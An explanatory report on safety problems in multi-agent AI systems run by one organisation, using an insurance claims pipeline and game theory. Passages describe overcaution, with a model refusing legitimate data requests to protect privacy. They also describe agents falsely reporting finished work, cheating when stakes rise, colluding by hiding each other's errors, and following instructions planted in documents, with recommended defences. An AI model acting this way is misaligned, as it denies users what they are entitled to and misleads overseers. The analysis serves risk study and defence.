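# Multi-agent safety problems when one organisation configures every AI agent

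## What it means for one principal to configure every agent

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents in which each can affect what the others do or know. In many such systems the agents answer to different people. A retailer's purchasing agent may bargain with a supplier's sales agent, each seeking the better price. In a single-principal system, one organisation writes every prompt, picks every model and sets every objective, so no agent appears to have a rival interest to defend. That removes a common source of trouble, but it does not make the group safe. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for companies from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, starts from the premise that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe collection.

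Deliberately connected systems of this kind are still uncommon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for a later Gradient Institute study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. As of mid-2026, they found organisations with several agents each, but few that had connected them by design. Coding tools were the main exception, since some already start extra worker agents to handle parts of a programming job in parallel.

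### A claims pipeline and its owner

In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz launched a system of AI agents in Australia to handle claims for food spoiled when storms cut the power. These claims are small and arrive all at once, because a storm can spoil the food in thousands of refrigerators. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents divide the work. A planner agent starts the process. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, and a fraud agent checks for fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum and reports it to the planner, while a cyber agent monitors data security. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions for a human claims handler, who reads the summary and makes the payment decision. A claim reaches the end of this chain in under five minutes.

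The owner of such a pipeline chooses the model behind each agent, writes the prompt, and sets the objective, either in words or as a score. It also grants permissions, so the payout agent might be able to read a policy file but not move money. The owner decides which agents each agent can message, and whether a message is free text or a form with fixed fields.

Some things are outside the organisation's direct control, including what the agents learned in training. Most companies rent a model from a developer that has already shaped its behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists several "principals" that Claude must serve: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. An insurer that built its pipeline on Claude would be an operator. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic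 intends for the model, and the company uses that document in training. The insurer has no part in this. Reid and colleagues still count an agent on a rented model as one agent that the vendor and the customer deploy jointly, which seems right for deciding who governs the system. But the agent has behaviours that the customer did not choose. A company that trains its own models has more influence, though it still has to find out what the model learned from the data and rewards it set.

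The owner also doesn't decide what each agent sees, which depends on the claim and on what the earlier agents passed along. If the intake step drops a line from a customer's letter, the fraud agent never reads it. The owner writes the prompts in advance, but the agents write messages to one another as they run, so each agent works partly from instructions and facts that no human wrote or checked.

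### Principals, agents, orchestrators and handoffs

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the pipeline above, that is the insurer, though Anthropic uses the word more broadly.

An agent is an AI system that acts in several steps towards a goal. In this report, it is usually a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query, and observes the result. Two running copies of one model with the same prompt count as two agents because each has its own context (the text it is working from) and may act differently.

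An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that both the delegator and the delegate can be either a human or an AI system. In a system with an orchestrator, the organisation writes the orchestrator's prompt, and the orchestrator writes the task descriptions for the other agents. The organisation's instructions therefore reach those agents indirectly. It writes every prompt that exists before the system starts, but not the task descriptions that the orchestrator writes afterwards.

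A handoff happens when one agent passes work or information to another. Some developers use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's programming guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it only when a specialist takes control of the conversation, not when a manager agent calls on specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply. Both are handoffs in the wider sense, because one agent has to rely on what another chose to pass on.

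### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Suppose an insurance policy has an excess of 100 dollars, the part of any loss that the customer pays. If the coverage agent subtracts the excess and the payout agent subtracts it again, the customer receives 100 dollars too little, although either agent's method would have been correct if the other had not subtracted it too.

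Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because the agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when goals partly overlap. An outcome falls short if another would serve at least one agent's goal better and none worse. For example, an intake agent scored on speed might send half-complete files to a fraud agent scored on accuracy, which sends them back. This lowers both scores, and a short checklist would have raised both.

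In collusion, the agents do cooperate, but their cooperation harms the principal or third parties. For example, an audit agent might leave the payout agent's mistakes out of the summary that the claims handler relies on. Textbook collusion involves parties with a reason to compete, such as firms that fix prices together. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to agents whose interests are already compatible but which are "jointly misaligned", and a single-principal system could contain such agents.

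Agents share a goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes, as when a team wins a prize together or not at all. Giving them the same instruction does not guarantee this. If two agents are both instructed to "settle more claims than any other agent", only one can succeed, so their objectives are symmetric but not shared. A system has a common payoff when every agent receives the same score, so that none can gain at another's expense.

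Hammond and colleagues think such common interests may be most likely to arise in practice when a single principal assigns several agents to one task. An owner might divide the work because its parts must happen in different places at once, because the whole is too complicated for one agent, or because a second agent can step in if one fails. They also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they make no such forecast for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse results. Better models should therefore reduce the problems of a single-principal system if its agents really do share interests, but could make them worse if the agents have developed separate goals.

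The division into three types leaves out some failures that come from incompetence or weak security and have little to do with goals, as when one agent misreads an invoice and every later agent accepts the figure. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cover such failures in a separate list of risk factors that cut across all three types.

### Where the single-principal case sits

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation. Several hospitals sharing one scheduling system would be multi/single, and a market of competing firms' agents is multi/multi. The insurer with its seven agents is single/multi.

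A company is many people. Critch and Krueger let an institution count as a single human if it is internally aligned and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one, and they call it an open research question when that holds. They also describe how a single stakeholder can become several. The makers of a powerful system may disagree about its use once it works, and outsiders may press for a share of control. Critch and Krueger had far more powerful technology in mind than claims software, but similar disagreements can arise on a small scale. A claims department that wants quick payments and a fraud department that wants fewer false ones may each edit the prompt of its own agent.

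A second scheme starts from the rules that bind the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance common to any two agents that interact:

| Tier | Who governs | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation deploys every agent and can change any part of the system | The owner knows where each agent came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations govern their own agents under rules that all have accepted | The shared agreement, or a party that runs the platform |
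| Open environments | No central authority; at most, voluntary standards | Verification of each counterpart, or no trust at all |

A single-principal system falls in the singular tier, but it can leave that tier even if its owner doesn't redesign it. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers gains an independent agent as soon as a customer sends one. Insurers already face this in sales. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) describes consumers' agents that collect quotes and compare premiums, and insurers that admit them on conditions. Reid and colleagues even list Allianz's food-claims system under federated governance, because customers use it on the insurer's terms. The seven agents inside it still belong to the insurer, so the system's tier depends on where one draws its boundary.

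The Gradient Institute's 2026 study concludes that defection and collusion have no counterpart within a single organisation. This conflicts with its 2025 study, in which Reid and colleagues listed six failure modes for agents under one organisation's control. Five can occur even when agents share the same goals: errors that cascade, garbled communication, blind spots common to similar models, a drift towards the majority view, and wrong assumptions about what other agents know. The sixth, "mixed motive dynamics", occurs when agents pursue individually sensible objectives but do worse collectively, "even under unified governance".

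Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "organisation". The 2026 study allows the word to mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team, so two quarrelling departments count as two organisations. But a single team can also give its agents conflicting targets, so one has to look at the agents' objectives, rather than count their owners, to tell whether they will end up in conflict.

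### Assigned and effective objectives

The assigned objective is the goal that the principal writes into an agent's prompt, score or training reward. The effective objective is the goal that best describes what the agent actually does. The term summarises behaviour, as in saying that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and does not imply that the agent has wishes or feelings.

Developers do not assume that an agent will behave as intended. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals in their document, and promise to be open about the differences. For companies that deploy agents, Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it at run time.

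That phrase covers two separate faults. The first is that the principal can assign an objective that differs from what it wants. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about a factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The factory's assigned and effective objectives were the same, so the fault was in the instruction. The second is that the instruction can be sound but the agent acts on a different objective. An agent told to "pay valid claims" might in effect pay any claim whose paperwork is complete.

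This other kind of fault can stay hidden for a long time. As long as honest customers send complete paperwork and dishonest ones do not, "pay valid claims" and "pay complete claims" produce the same decisions, until someone submits a well-forged invoice. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* mentions dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early. This comparison is useful, but it can expose a difference only after a claim comes in for which the two objectives produce different decisions.

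### The ideal case

Sole control would remove every danger peculiar to groups of agents if five assumptions held:

1. The principal has one consistent ranking of outcomes, and no outsider intrudes on the system.
2. Every agent has that ranking as its assigned objective.
3. Every agent acts on it.
4. The agents share all the relevant information.
5. The agents can compute the best joint plan, and they follow it.

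Let *U* be the principal's ranking, *A*ᵢ the objective assigned to agent *i*, and *E*ᵢ that agent's effective objective. The assumptions about objectives are then that *E*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ = *U* for every agent. Because agents usually act under uncertainty, *U* has to rank risks as well as certain results. For example, it has to determine whether paying everyone else a day sooner is worth a one-in-fifty chance of paying a fraudster.

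A ranking is consistent if it does not run in a circle. An insurer that prefers speed to thoroughness, thoroughness to low cost, and low cost to speed has no best plan for its agents to find. A business that serves the public will struggle to meet the condition about outsiders, because its agents must read letters and invoices from strangers even if the pipeline is closed to other companies' agents.

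If *E*ᵢ = *U* throughout, conflict is impossible by definition, and the agents have no separate purpose for which to collude against their principal. They can still miscoordinate. Economists call it a team problem when members share a payoff but know different things and act separately, and the lack of shared information makes it difficult. Even with full information, the agents have to settle on one of a great many plans. If seven agents can each choose among ten actions, there are ten million combinations of actions for a single claim.

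If all five assumptions held, the seven agents would behave like one well-informed decision-maker that can do seven jobs at once. They could still harm customers. For example, if an insurer's ranking favoured refusing valid claims, its agents would refuse them efficiently. But a single agent with the same instructions would do the same, so the number of agents would not be the cause of the harm.

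An owner controls some of these conditions more than others. It can paste one objective into seven prompts in a few minutes, but it has no comparable way to make seven models act on that objective. For each assumption, the questions are what fails when it no longer holds and how much of that failure the owner can repair.

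## Conflicts that disappear under one principal, and the conditions for it

If agents act on whatever objective their owner assigns, several conflicts that economists have studied between separate owners disappear when all the agents have one owner. These conflicts, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest, arise only if one party can gain at another's expense.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a shared score

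In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two insurers share a register of fraudulent invoices. Each has an agent that can either contribute its insurer's cases or only read the other's. Contributing takes effort and mostly helps the other insurer.

| First agent | Second agent | Separate scores | Sum |
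|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contributes | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Contributes | Only reads | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Only reads | Contributes | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Only reads | Only reads | 1 and 1 | 2 |

When the agents are scored separately, the first agent always does better by only reading. If the second contributes, the first gets 5 instead of 3, and if the second only reads, the first gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for the second agent, so both only read, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both contributed.

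If one insurer buys the other and gives each agent the sum of both scores, contributing becomes a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the second agent contributes, the first gets 6 by contributing and 5 by only reading. If the second only reads, the first gets 5 by contributing and 2 by only reading. The merger changes the scoring but not the register or the effort.

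Adding up the scores doesn't always make cooperation dominant. Let *R* be each player's payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when both defect, *T* the payoff of a lone defector and *S* that of a lone cooperator. Under the sum, cooperation is dominant if 2*R* > *T* + *S* > 2*P*. The figures above meet this condition, since 6 > 5 > 2. If mutual cooperation instead gave each player 4 and mutual defection gave each 3, the sums would be 8 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 6 when both defect. An agent that expected the other to defect would do better to defect too. The agents would no longer be in conflict, since both would prefer the 8, but they would still have to settle on the same plan.

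The common score doesn't have to be a plain sum, but it will lead the agents to the outcome the owner wants only if it ranks outcomes the way the owner does.

### Bargains that fail

Two parties can also fail to make a deal that would benefit both. Say a motor insurer has booked a loss assessor for an afternoon, and a home insurer would like to take over the booking. The afternoon is worth between 0 and 100 dollars to each, with every value equally likely, and each insurer knows only its own value. If it is worth 50 dollars to the motor insurer and 60 to the home insurer, a sale at 55 would leave both better off. But the motor insurer can get a better price by overstating its value, and the home insurer by understating its own, so they sometimes fail to agree on a price.

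Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can cure this completely. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller whose valuations are private and independent, and could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. They asked for rules with four properties:

1. Each side does best by reporting its true valuation if the other does so.
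2. Either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
3. No outsider puts in money.
4. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

No rules have all four. In the assessor example, the best rules without a subsidy produce a sale only when the buyer's figure is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. One simple procedure that achieves this is for both sides to name a price at once and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its true figure plus 25 dollars, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its own plus about 8 dollars. The motor insurer asks for about 58 dollars, the home insurer offers about 48, and there is no sale. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gain. An outsider could pay the two sides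 to be honest, but this would take at least 16.67 dollars per negotiation, which is the entire average gain from trading perfectly.

If one group owns both insurers, it can score both agents by how much the assessor's afternoon is worth to the whole group. Each agent then does best to report its true figure, because a false one could only send the assessor to the less valuable job. The assessor goes to the home insurer, and the agents don't need to agree on a price.

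An owner could also prevent failed bargains between departments without giving them a common score, because the theorem applies only when all four properties are required at once. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found rules that achieve honesty and every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but under which some participants may expect to lose. Separate companies would refuse to take part, whereas a head office can require its departments to do so. It can also pay the subsidy, since the money stays within the group.

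Separate owners can sometimes trade efficiently. The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the trader holds the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxed that assumption and showed that efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

### Lies between agents

A lie is useful to an agent if the truth would lead the listener to do something the agent doesn't want. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value.

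Suppose a repair firm's agent inspects a house and finds damage that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The insurer's agent aims to pay exactly the amount of the damage, while the repair firm's agent aims for 10 more. Each agent's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the payment and its ideal. If the insurer's agent believed exact damage reports, the repair firm's agent would add 10 to each one. The insurer's agent would learn to subtract 10, the repair firm's agent would then add 20, and soon the insurer's agent could learn nothing from exact figures.

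The repair firm can still credibly report a range, either below 30 or above it, and the insurer then pays the middle of that range, which is 15 or 65. If the damage is exactly 30, the repair firm wants 40, which is 25 away from both payments, so it has no reason to prefer either report. It prefers the lower payment when the damage is below 30 and the higher one when the damage is above 30, so it reports the range truthfully. With a bias of 25 or more, it can't credibly report even the range.

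Suppose the insurer's own assessment agent replaces the repair firm and has zero bias. If the damage is 37, the agent reports 37 and the insurer pays 37. That payment is the best outcome under the agent's objective, so no false report could improve on it.

The agents still need a common language. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a game in which players vote "yes" or "no" on whether to join a hunt. The slides note that the two words are purely conventions and that the game also has an equilibrium in which messages convey nothing. Agents with a common payoff can also end up in such an equilibrium, because a sender gains nothing from a careful report if the receiver ignores it. A common payoff removes the motive to mislead, but the owner still has to make sure that the agent filling in a field labelled "damage" and the agent reading it interpret the label the same way.

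### Threats and promises

Separate owners can also do damage by the negotiators they choose. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that one can gain by delegating a negotiation to someone with different incentives, especially someone less desperate for a deal. A principal has limited control over what a human negotiator wants, but can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that owners might compete to send ever tougher agents and destroy the gains the agents were supposed to divide.

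Suppose two agents have 100 dollars to divide. Two accommodating agents take 50 each. A stubborn agent, which rejects anything below 60, gets 60 from an accommodating one, but two stubborn agents reach no deal and get nothing. If the agents have different owners, an owner that expects an accommodating opponent should send a stubborn agent, and if both owners reason this way, both get nothing. Someone who owns both agents gets 100 dollars in total unless both are stubborn, and so gains nothing by making either one stubborn.

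Threats become pointless for a similar reason. Suppose a fraud agent threatens to hold back a file unless the payout agent handles the fraud agent's cases first. If both agents have the same score, carrying out the threat would lower the fraud agent's own score. And if handling those cases first would raise the shared score, the payout agent would do it without a threat.

Promises between separate owners are fragile because one side may back out after the other has done its part. Companies limit this risk with contracts and reputations. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents could read one another's source code. An agent could then cooperate only if the other's code does the same, which makes cooperation possible even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with separate payoffs. An owner of both agents doesn't need this arrangement, because it can give them a common score.

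### Joint pricing and the customer

The table for the fraud register could also describe two brands of home insurance, with "contributes" replaced by "keeps the price high" and "only reads" replaced by "undercuts". Undercutting is dominant when the brands have separate owners, but keeping the price high is dominant when they have the same owner. Customers then pay more, and the table does not include their losses.

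If the brands belonged to competitors, an agreement on prices would be illegal under section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which covers agreements between separate entities that restrain trade. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1. Copperweld, which made steel tubing through its subsidiary Regal, had warned suppliers and banks about dealing with a new competitor, and a jury found that parent and subsidiary had conspired. The Court reversed that finding by five votes to three. It reasoned that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", so an agreement between them does not bring together economic power that had previously served different interests.

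The Court conceded that this leaves a gap, because a single firm with the combined market power of two can restrain trade just as much as the two could by agreement. Other US rules cover part of the gap. Authorities can examine a merger before the parts come under one owner, and the law on monopolies applies afterwards. The legal label still matters little to an outsider. In this case, the new competitor opened nine months late because a supplier cancelled its order after receiving Copperweld's letter, and the delay would have been the same whether or not the law says a parent can conspire with its subsidiary.

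Pricing agents that belong to one insurer are therefore not colluding in the antitrust sense, although they may be in the wider sense that includes harm to third parties. An owner of two brands can write a higher price into both prompts. Independent sellers' algorithms can reach a similar result more slowly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms had no explicit channel of communication. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted the algorithms.

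The ruling covers subsidiaries that the parent wholly owns. According to CCBJ's *The Majority-Owned Venture*, many US lawyers used to extend it to ventures in which one party held at least 51%, but a later Supreme Court case, *American Needle*, left this uncertain. An organisation that configures every agent in a joint venture may therefore still have a partner whose interests count separately.

### Users and departments that disagree

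The arguments so far assume that all the agents act on a single ranking. A company can lose that single ranking through internal disagreement alone, for example between its claims and fraud departments. If both departments send instructions to the same agent, the conflict occurs within that agent.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models as agents serving several users. They modelled each user *i* as a separate principal with a utility function *U*ᵢ and a priority weight *w*ᵢ. The agent should choose the action that maximises the weighted sum of the *U*ᵢ, within rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. In theory this restores a single principal, because fixed weights and rules amount to one ranking of actions. The researchers set the weights and rules in advance and measured whether the models followed them.

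The tests used three kinds of office scenario with invented staff. In the first, users gave instructions that might conflict. For example, a chief executive ordered a halt to development of a new model, while an engineer asked to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The agent had to select and carry out the instructions that the hierarchy allowed. In the second, the agent guarded confidential data such as salaries, and some users tried to persuade it to bypass the rules. In the third, it arranged a meeting among people with different free hours.

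Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' instructions conflicted. GLM-5.3, which had the best average across the scenarios, fell from 94.2% when they agreed to 91.2% when they conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at choosing which instructions to follow, scoring 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused instructions. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 compared with 94.5 for GPT-5.1.

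The conflict itself may not have caused these drops. For four models, Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting cases with only the highest-ranking users' requests, one user at a time. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and by about 6 for GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Something other than the conflict must have made those cases difficult for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

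They also reran the other two scenarios with only one person talking to the agent. In the meeting task, one organiser answered for everybody, using the same calendars. In the data task, the person trying to get past the rules was alone with the agent. The meeting figures below cover cases where people gave their availability at the start. The privacy score, out of 100, measures how well the agent kept confidential data from people without permission to see it.

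| Model | Meetings arranged, several users | Meetings arranged, one organiser | Privacy score, several users | Privacy score, attacker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 89.7% | 78.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 94.4% | 100.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 76.9% | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9% | 90.3% | 96.9 | 88.5 |

Every model did better with a single organiser, by 21 to 32 points. The people in the meeting task mostly shared the goal of finding a time that suited them all, so most of this gain probably comes from not having to keep track of several people's answers. On privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected data better when the attacker was alone, while the other three models protected it worse. Yang and colleagues think the presence of legitimate users reminded those three models of the policy.

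An owner can try to settle disputes by stating who has priority, but the model may apply a different ranking. When the researchers gave the most junior job titles the highest authority and explained that authority came from owning the task, three of the four models were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it partly relied on seniority.

All of these tests involved one agent with several simulated users, so they didn't directly test a pipeline of several agents. An insurer would face the same difficulty with any agent that takes requests from more than one department. If each department has its own agent and writes that agent's prompt, the agents' objectives differ, and the prisoner's dilemma can return with its original scores.

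### Data that reaches the wrong person

Users of one system can have conflicting interests in information even if their instructions never conflict. Two neighbours who file insurance claims after the same storm both want a quick payment, but neither wants the other to know what they kept at home. Reid and colleagues call it context leakage when data that a system handles for one principal appears in another's context. They attribute it partly to training, since most models learn from single-user conversations and get little practice in tracking who may know what.

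In a 2024 paper by Mireshghallah and others, models that summarised meetings between several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. Yang and colleagues' later results are better but show that protection can weaken during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy overall, but only 60.4 for usefulness to people who were entitled to the data. It protected private information partly by refusing legitimate requests.

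Sole control helps a good deal here because the owner can change the design without asking anyone. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each principal, so that an agent working on one neighbour's claim never holds the other neighbour's file. An owner can also give agents placeholders instead of real names and sums, and have ordinary software fill in the values after checking who may see them. Free-text messages between agents weaken these protections because the receiving agent can't tell which details the sender included on purpose and which it should have removed.

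### Outside agents and planted instructions

A customer's or supplier's own agent brings a second principal into the system. Reid and colleagues report that the software company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, although the suppliers' negotiators are still human. If suppliers use agents too, both sides will have private valuations and the right to walk away, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, and reason to misstate those valuations.

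Reid and colleagues list tactics that such agents might use, some of which researchers have observed in simulations. An agent might claim to have finished a job it did not do, or behave well for a long time and then cheat when the stakes are highest. It might also find and exploit a flaw in the other side's agent. An insurer's agents could be easy targets if their owner configured them only to deal with one another. Agents with a common payoff should tell one another the highest price they would pay when the recipient can use that information, but a repair firm's agent that learned this price would have no reason to charge less.

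The owner can no longer fix this by changing every agent's score, because it controls only its own agents. It can still require a person to approve large or irreversible commitments, negotiate a period in which either party may cancel, and withhold its limits from the agent that talks to outsiders.

Outsiders can influence a system without connecting an agent to it. Language models receive both instructions and information as text, so they may treat a command in a document as if it came from their principal. A letter or a web page can give an agent an objective that its owner never wrote. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts to influence agents this way within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

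Sole ownership can make a planted instruction more dangerous once it is inside the system. Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume that requests from earlier agents have the principal's approval. In a system with one owner that assumption is usually right, so it is easy to leave unchecked. But if a document has misled the intake agent, the payout agent receives an outsider's request from an agent it trusts. Reid and colleagues recommend that a system check authority again at every sensitive action, instead of treating a message from another agent as proof of authority. Another safeguard is to have an agent with no power to act read outside material first and pass on a paraphrase.

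### The developer's part in the agent

The company that trained the model is a second party, even if it never looks at a claim. Hadfield and Koh explain that after a model has learned to predict text, its developer may train it towards answers that human evaluators are likely to prefer, or towards a set of written principles. Filters and hidden instructions can change its output further. They compare this process to an incomplete contract, since no reward can specify everything the designer wants. They conclude that even if the agents do optimise something, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

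A developer usually differs from a supplier as a second party. It isn't bargaining with the insurer over individual claims, and its influence tends to push all agents built on the same model in the same direction. If the developer has trained a model to be cautious about refusing customers, the coverage agent and the payout agent will share that caution. They may then agree with each other but disagree with their owner. If an owner buys models from several developers, its agents could behave differently even with the same prompt.

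Hadfield and Koh also ask, as a question for research, whether a seller of AI agents might profit from agents that keep prices high for everyone who buys them. They report no case of it. There is a more immediate doubt about the assumption at the start of this section, because the prisoner's dilemma disappears only if an agent reliably treats 6 as better than 5. They cite experiments in which language models behave as if they maximised a consistent utility, and others that cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences that anyone can steer.

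### What has gone, and on what terms

For agents that do act on a common payoff, the conflicts between separate owners are gone, and the following changes could bring them back:

| Conflict | What removes it | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Defection in a prisoner's dilemma | One score for both agents, with 2*R* > *T* + *S* > 2*P* if cooperation is to be dominant | Separate scores for agents or departments |
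| Failure to agree on a worthwhile deal | A common score, or an owner that can compel participation or pay a subsidy | A counterpart from another company that can walk away |
| Strategic lying | No difference between the outcomes that sender and receiver want | A department, an outsider or a developer that gives the sender a different preference |
| Threats and broken promises | No separate gain to extract | Rival owners that each configure their own agent |

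All four rows hold only if the principal has settled its internal disputes and the system keeps outsiders from rewriting its agents' instructions. None of this protects customers unless the principal's ranking includes their interests or the law intervenes. The agents also keep their private knowledge. The assessment agent sees damage that the payout agent can't see. It no longer has a reason to hide the damage figure, but it still has to pass it on.

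## Agents that share a goal but know different things

Agents that want the same outcome can still do worse together than one well-informed agent would, because each acts on only part of the information. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s in a field called team theory. Saldi (2023), in *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces*, traces the field to the economist Jacob Marschak, who later wrote *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) with Roy Radner. Because team members share a payoff, any shortfall comes from the information structure, meaning what each member knows when it acts.

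### Rules written in advance

A team chooses its decision rules before anyone has observed anything. A decision rule specifies what a member will do for each thing it might observe. Let *x* be the state of the world, *y*ᵢ what member *i* observes, *d*ᵢ its rule, and *u* the common payoff. The team chooses *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ to maximise the expected value

E[*u*(*d*₁(*y*₁), …, *d*ₙ(*y*ₙ), *x*)].

Each agent's rule can depend only on what that agent observes. If the payout agent never sees the weather report, no rule can make its payments depend on that report.

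A prompt works much like a decision rule. For example, "Pay if the policy covers spoiled food and the loss is under 500 dollars" specifies what an agent should do with any file it might receive. An owner that writes every prompt can design all the rules to fit together, while separate owners would have to negotiate to do the same.

### The cost of separate information

Suppose an insurer has two agents that book loss assessors, one for the north of a city and one for the south. Each starts from the usual number of bookings and adjusts it up or down. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the adjustments, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be how far each district's need differs from normal that day. Both agents receive the payoff

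2*a*₁*x*₁ + 2*a*₂*x*₂ − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q*·*a*₁*a*₂.

The first two terms reward adjustments that follow the need, and the squares penalise large adjustments. The last term links the agents. If *q* is above zero, two increases at once incur an extra penalty because both agents draw on the same assessors. An increase in one district and a cut in the other incur a smaller penalty, because an assessor can drive from one district to the other. The two needs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

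If both agents see both needs, the northern agent's best adjustment is (*x*₁ − *q*·*x*₂)/(1 − *q*²), the southern agent's is the same with *x*₁ and *x*₂ swapped, and the expected payoff is 2/(1 − *q*²). If each agent sees only its own district, it can't allow for the other district's need, which is zero on average. The best rule is then to adjust by exactly the local need, and the expected payoff is 2 for any *q*.

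| *q* | Shared information | Separate information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 5.56 | 2 | 3.56 |

To see where the loss arises, suppose each district's need is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below normal, and *q* is 0.8. When both needs are above normal, well-informed agents add 0.56 each and get 1.11, while agents that see only their own district add 1 each and get 0.4. When the north is above normal and the south below, well-informed agents shift 5 bookings north and get 10, while agents that see only their own district shift 1 and get 3.6. The averages are 5.56 for well-informed agents and 2 for the others, as in the table.

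The agents' interests never conflict. The loss comes from their interdependence, and it disappears when *q* is 0 because neither agent then needs to know what the other is doing. The agents already follow the best rules for what they can see, so the owner has to change what they see to recover the loss, and rewriting the prompts won't help.

A single handoff, in which the northern agent reports its need before the southern agent acts, recovers half the loss. At *q* = 0.8, it raises the expected payoff from 2 to 3.78. To get the full gain, the owner must also change the northern agent's rule so that the agent adjusts by 2.78 times its local need and relies on the southern agent to compensate. If only the southern agent's rule changes, the payoff is 2.64. An owner that adds a message between two agents should therefore reconsider the sender's prompt as well as the receiver's.

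### When no agent can improve alone

Owners often tune prompts one at a time. Suppose an owner stops when no change to a single agent's rule, with the others held fixed, would raise the team's expected payoff. The resulting rules are called person-by-person optimal, but they may still be far from the best combination of rules.

*Deep Teams* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019) gives a simple example in which two agents each choose a number of zero or more, and the team wants to minimise the larger one. The numbers could be the times the agents take to process a claim that is ready only when both have finished. If both take ten minutes, neither can speed up the claim by working faster alone. Every pair of equal times is therefore person-by-person optimal, although the team does best only when both times are zero.

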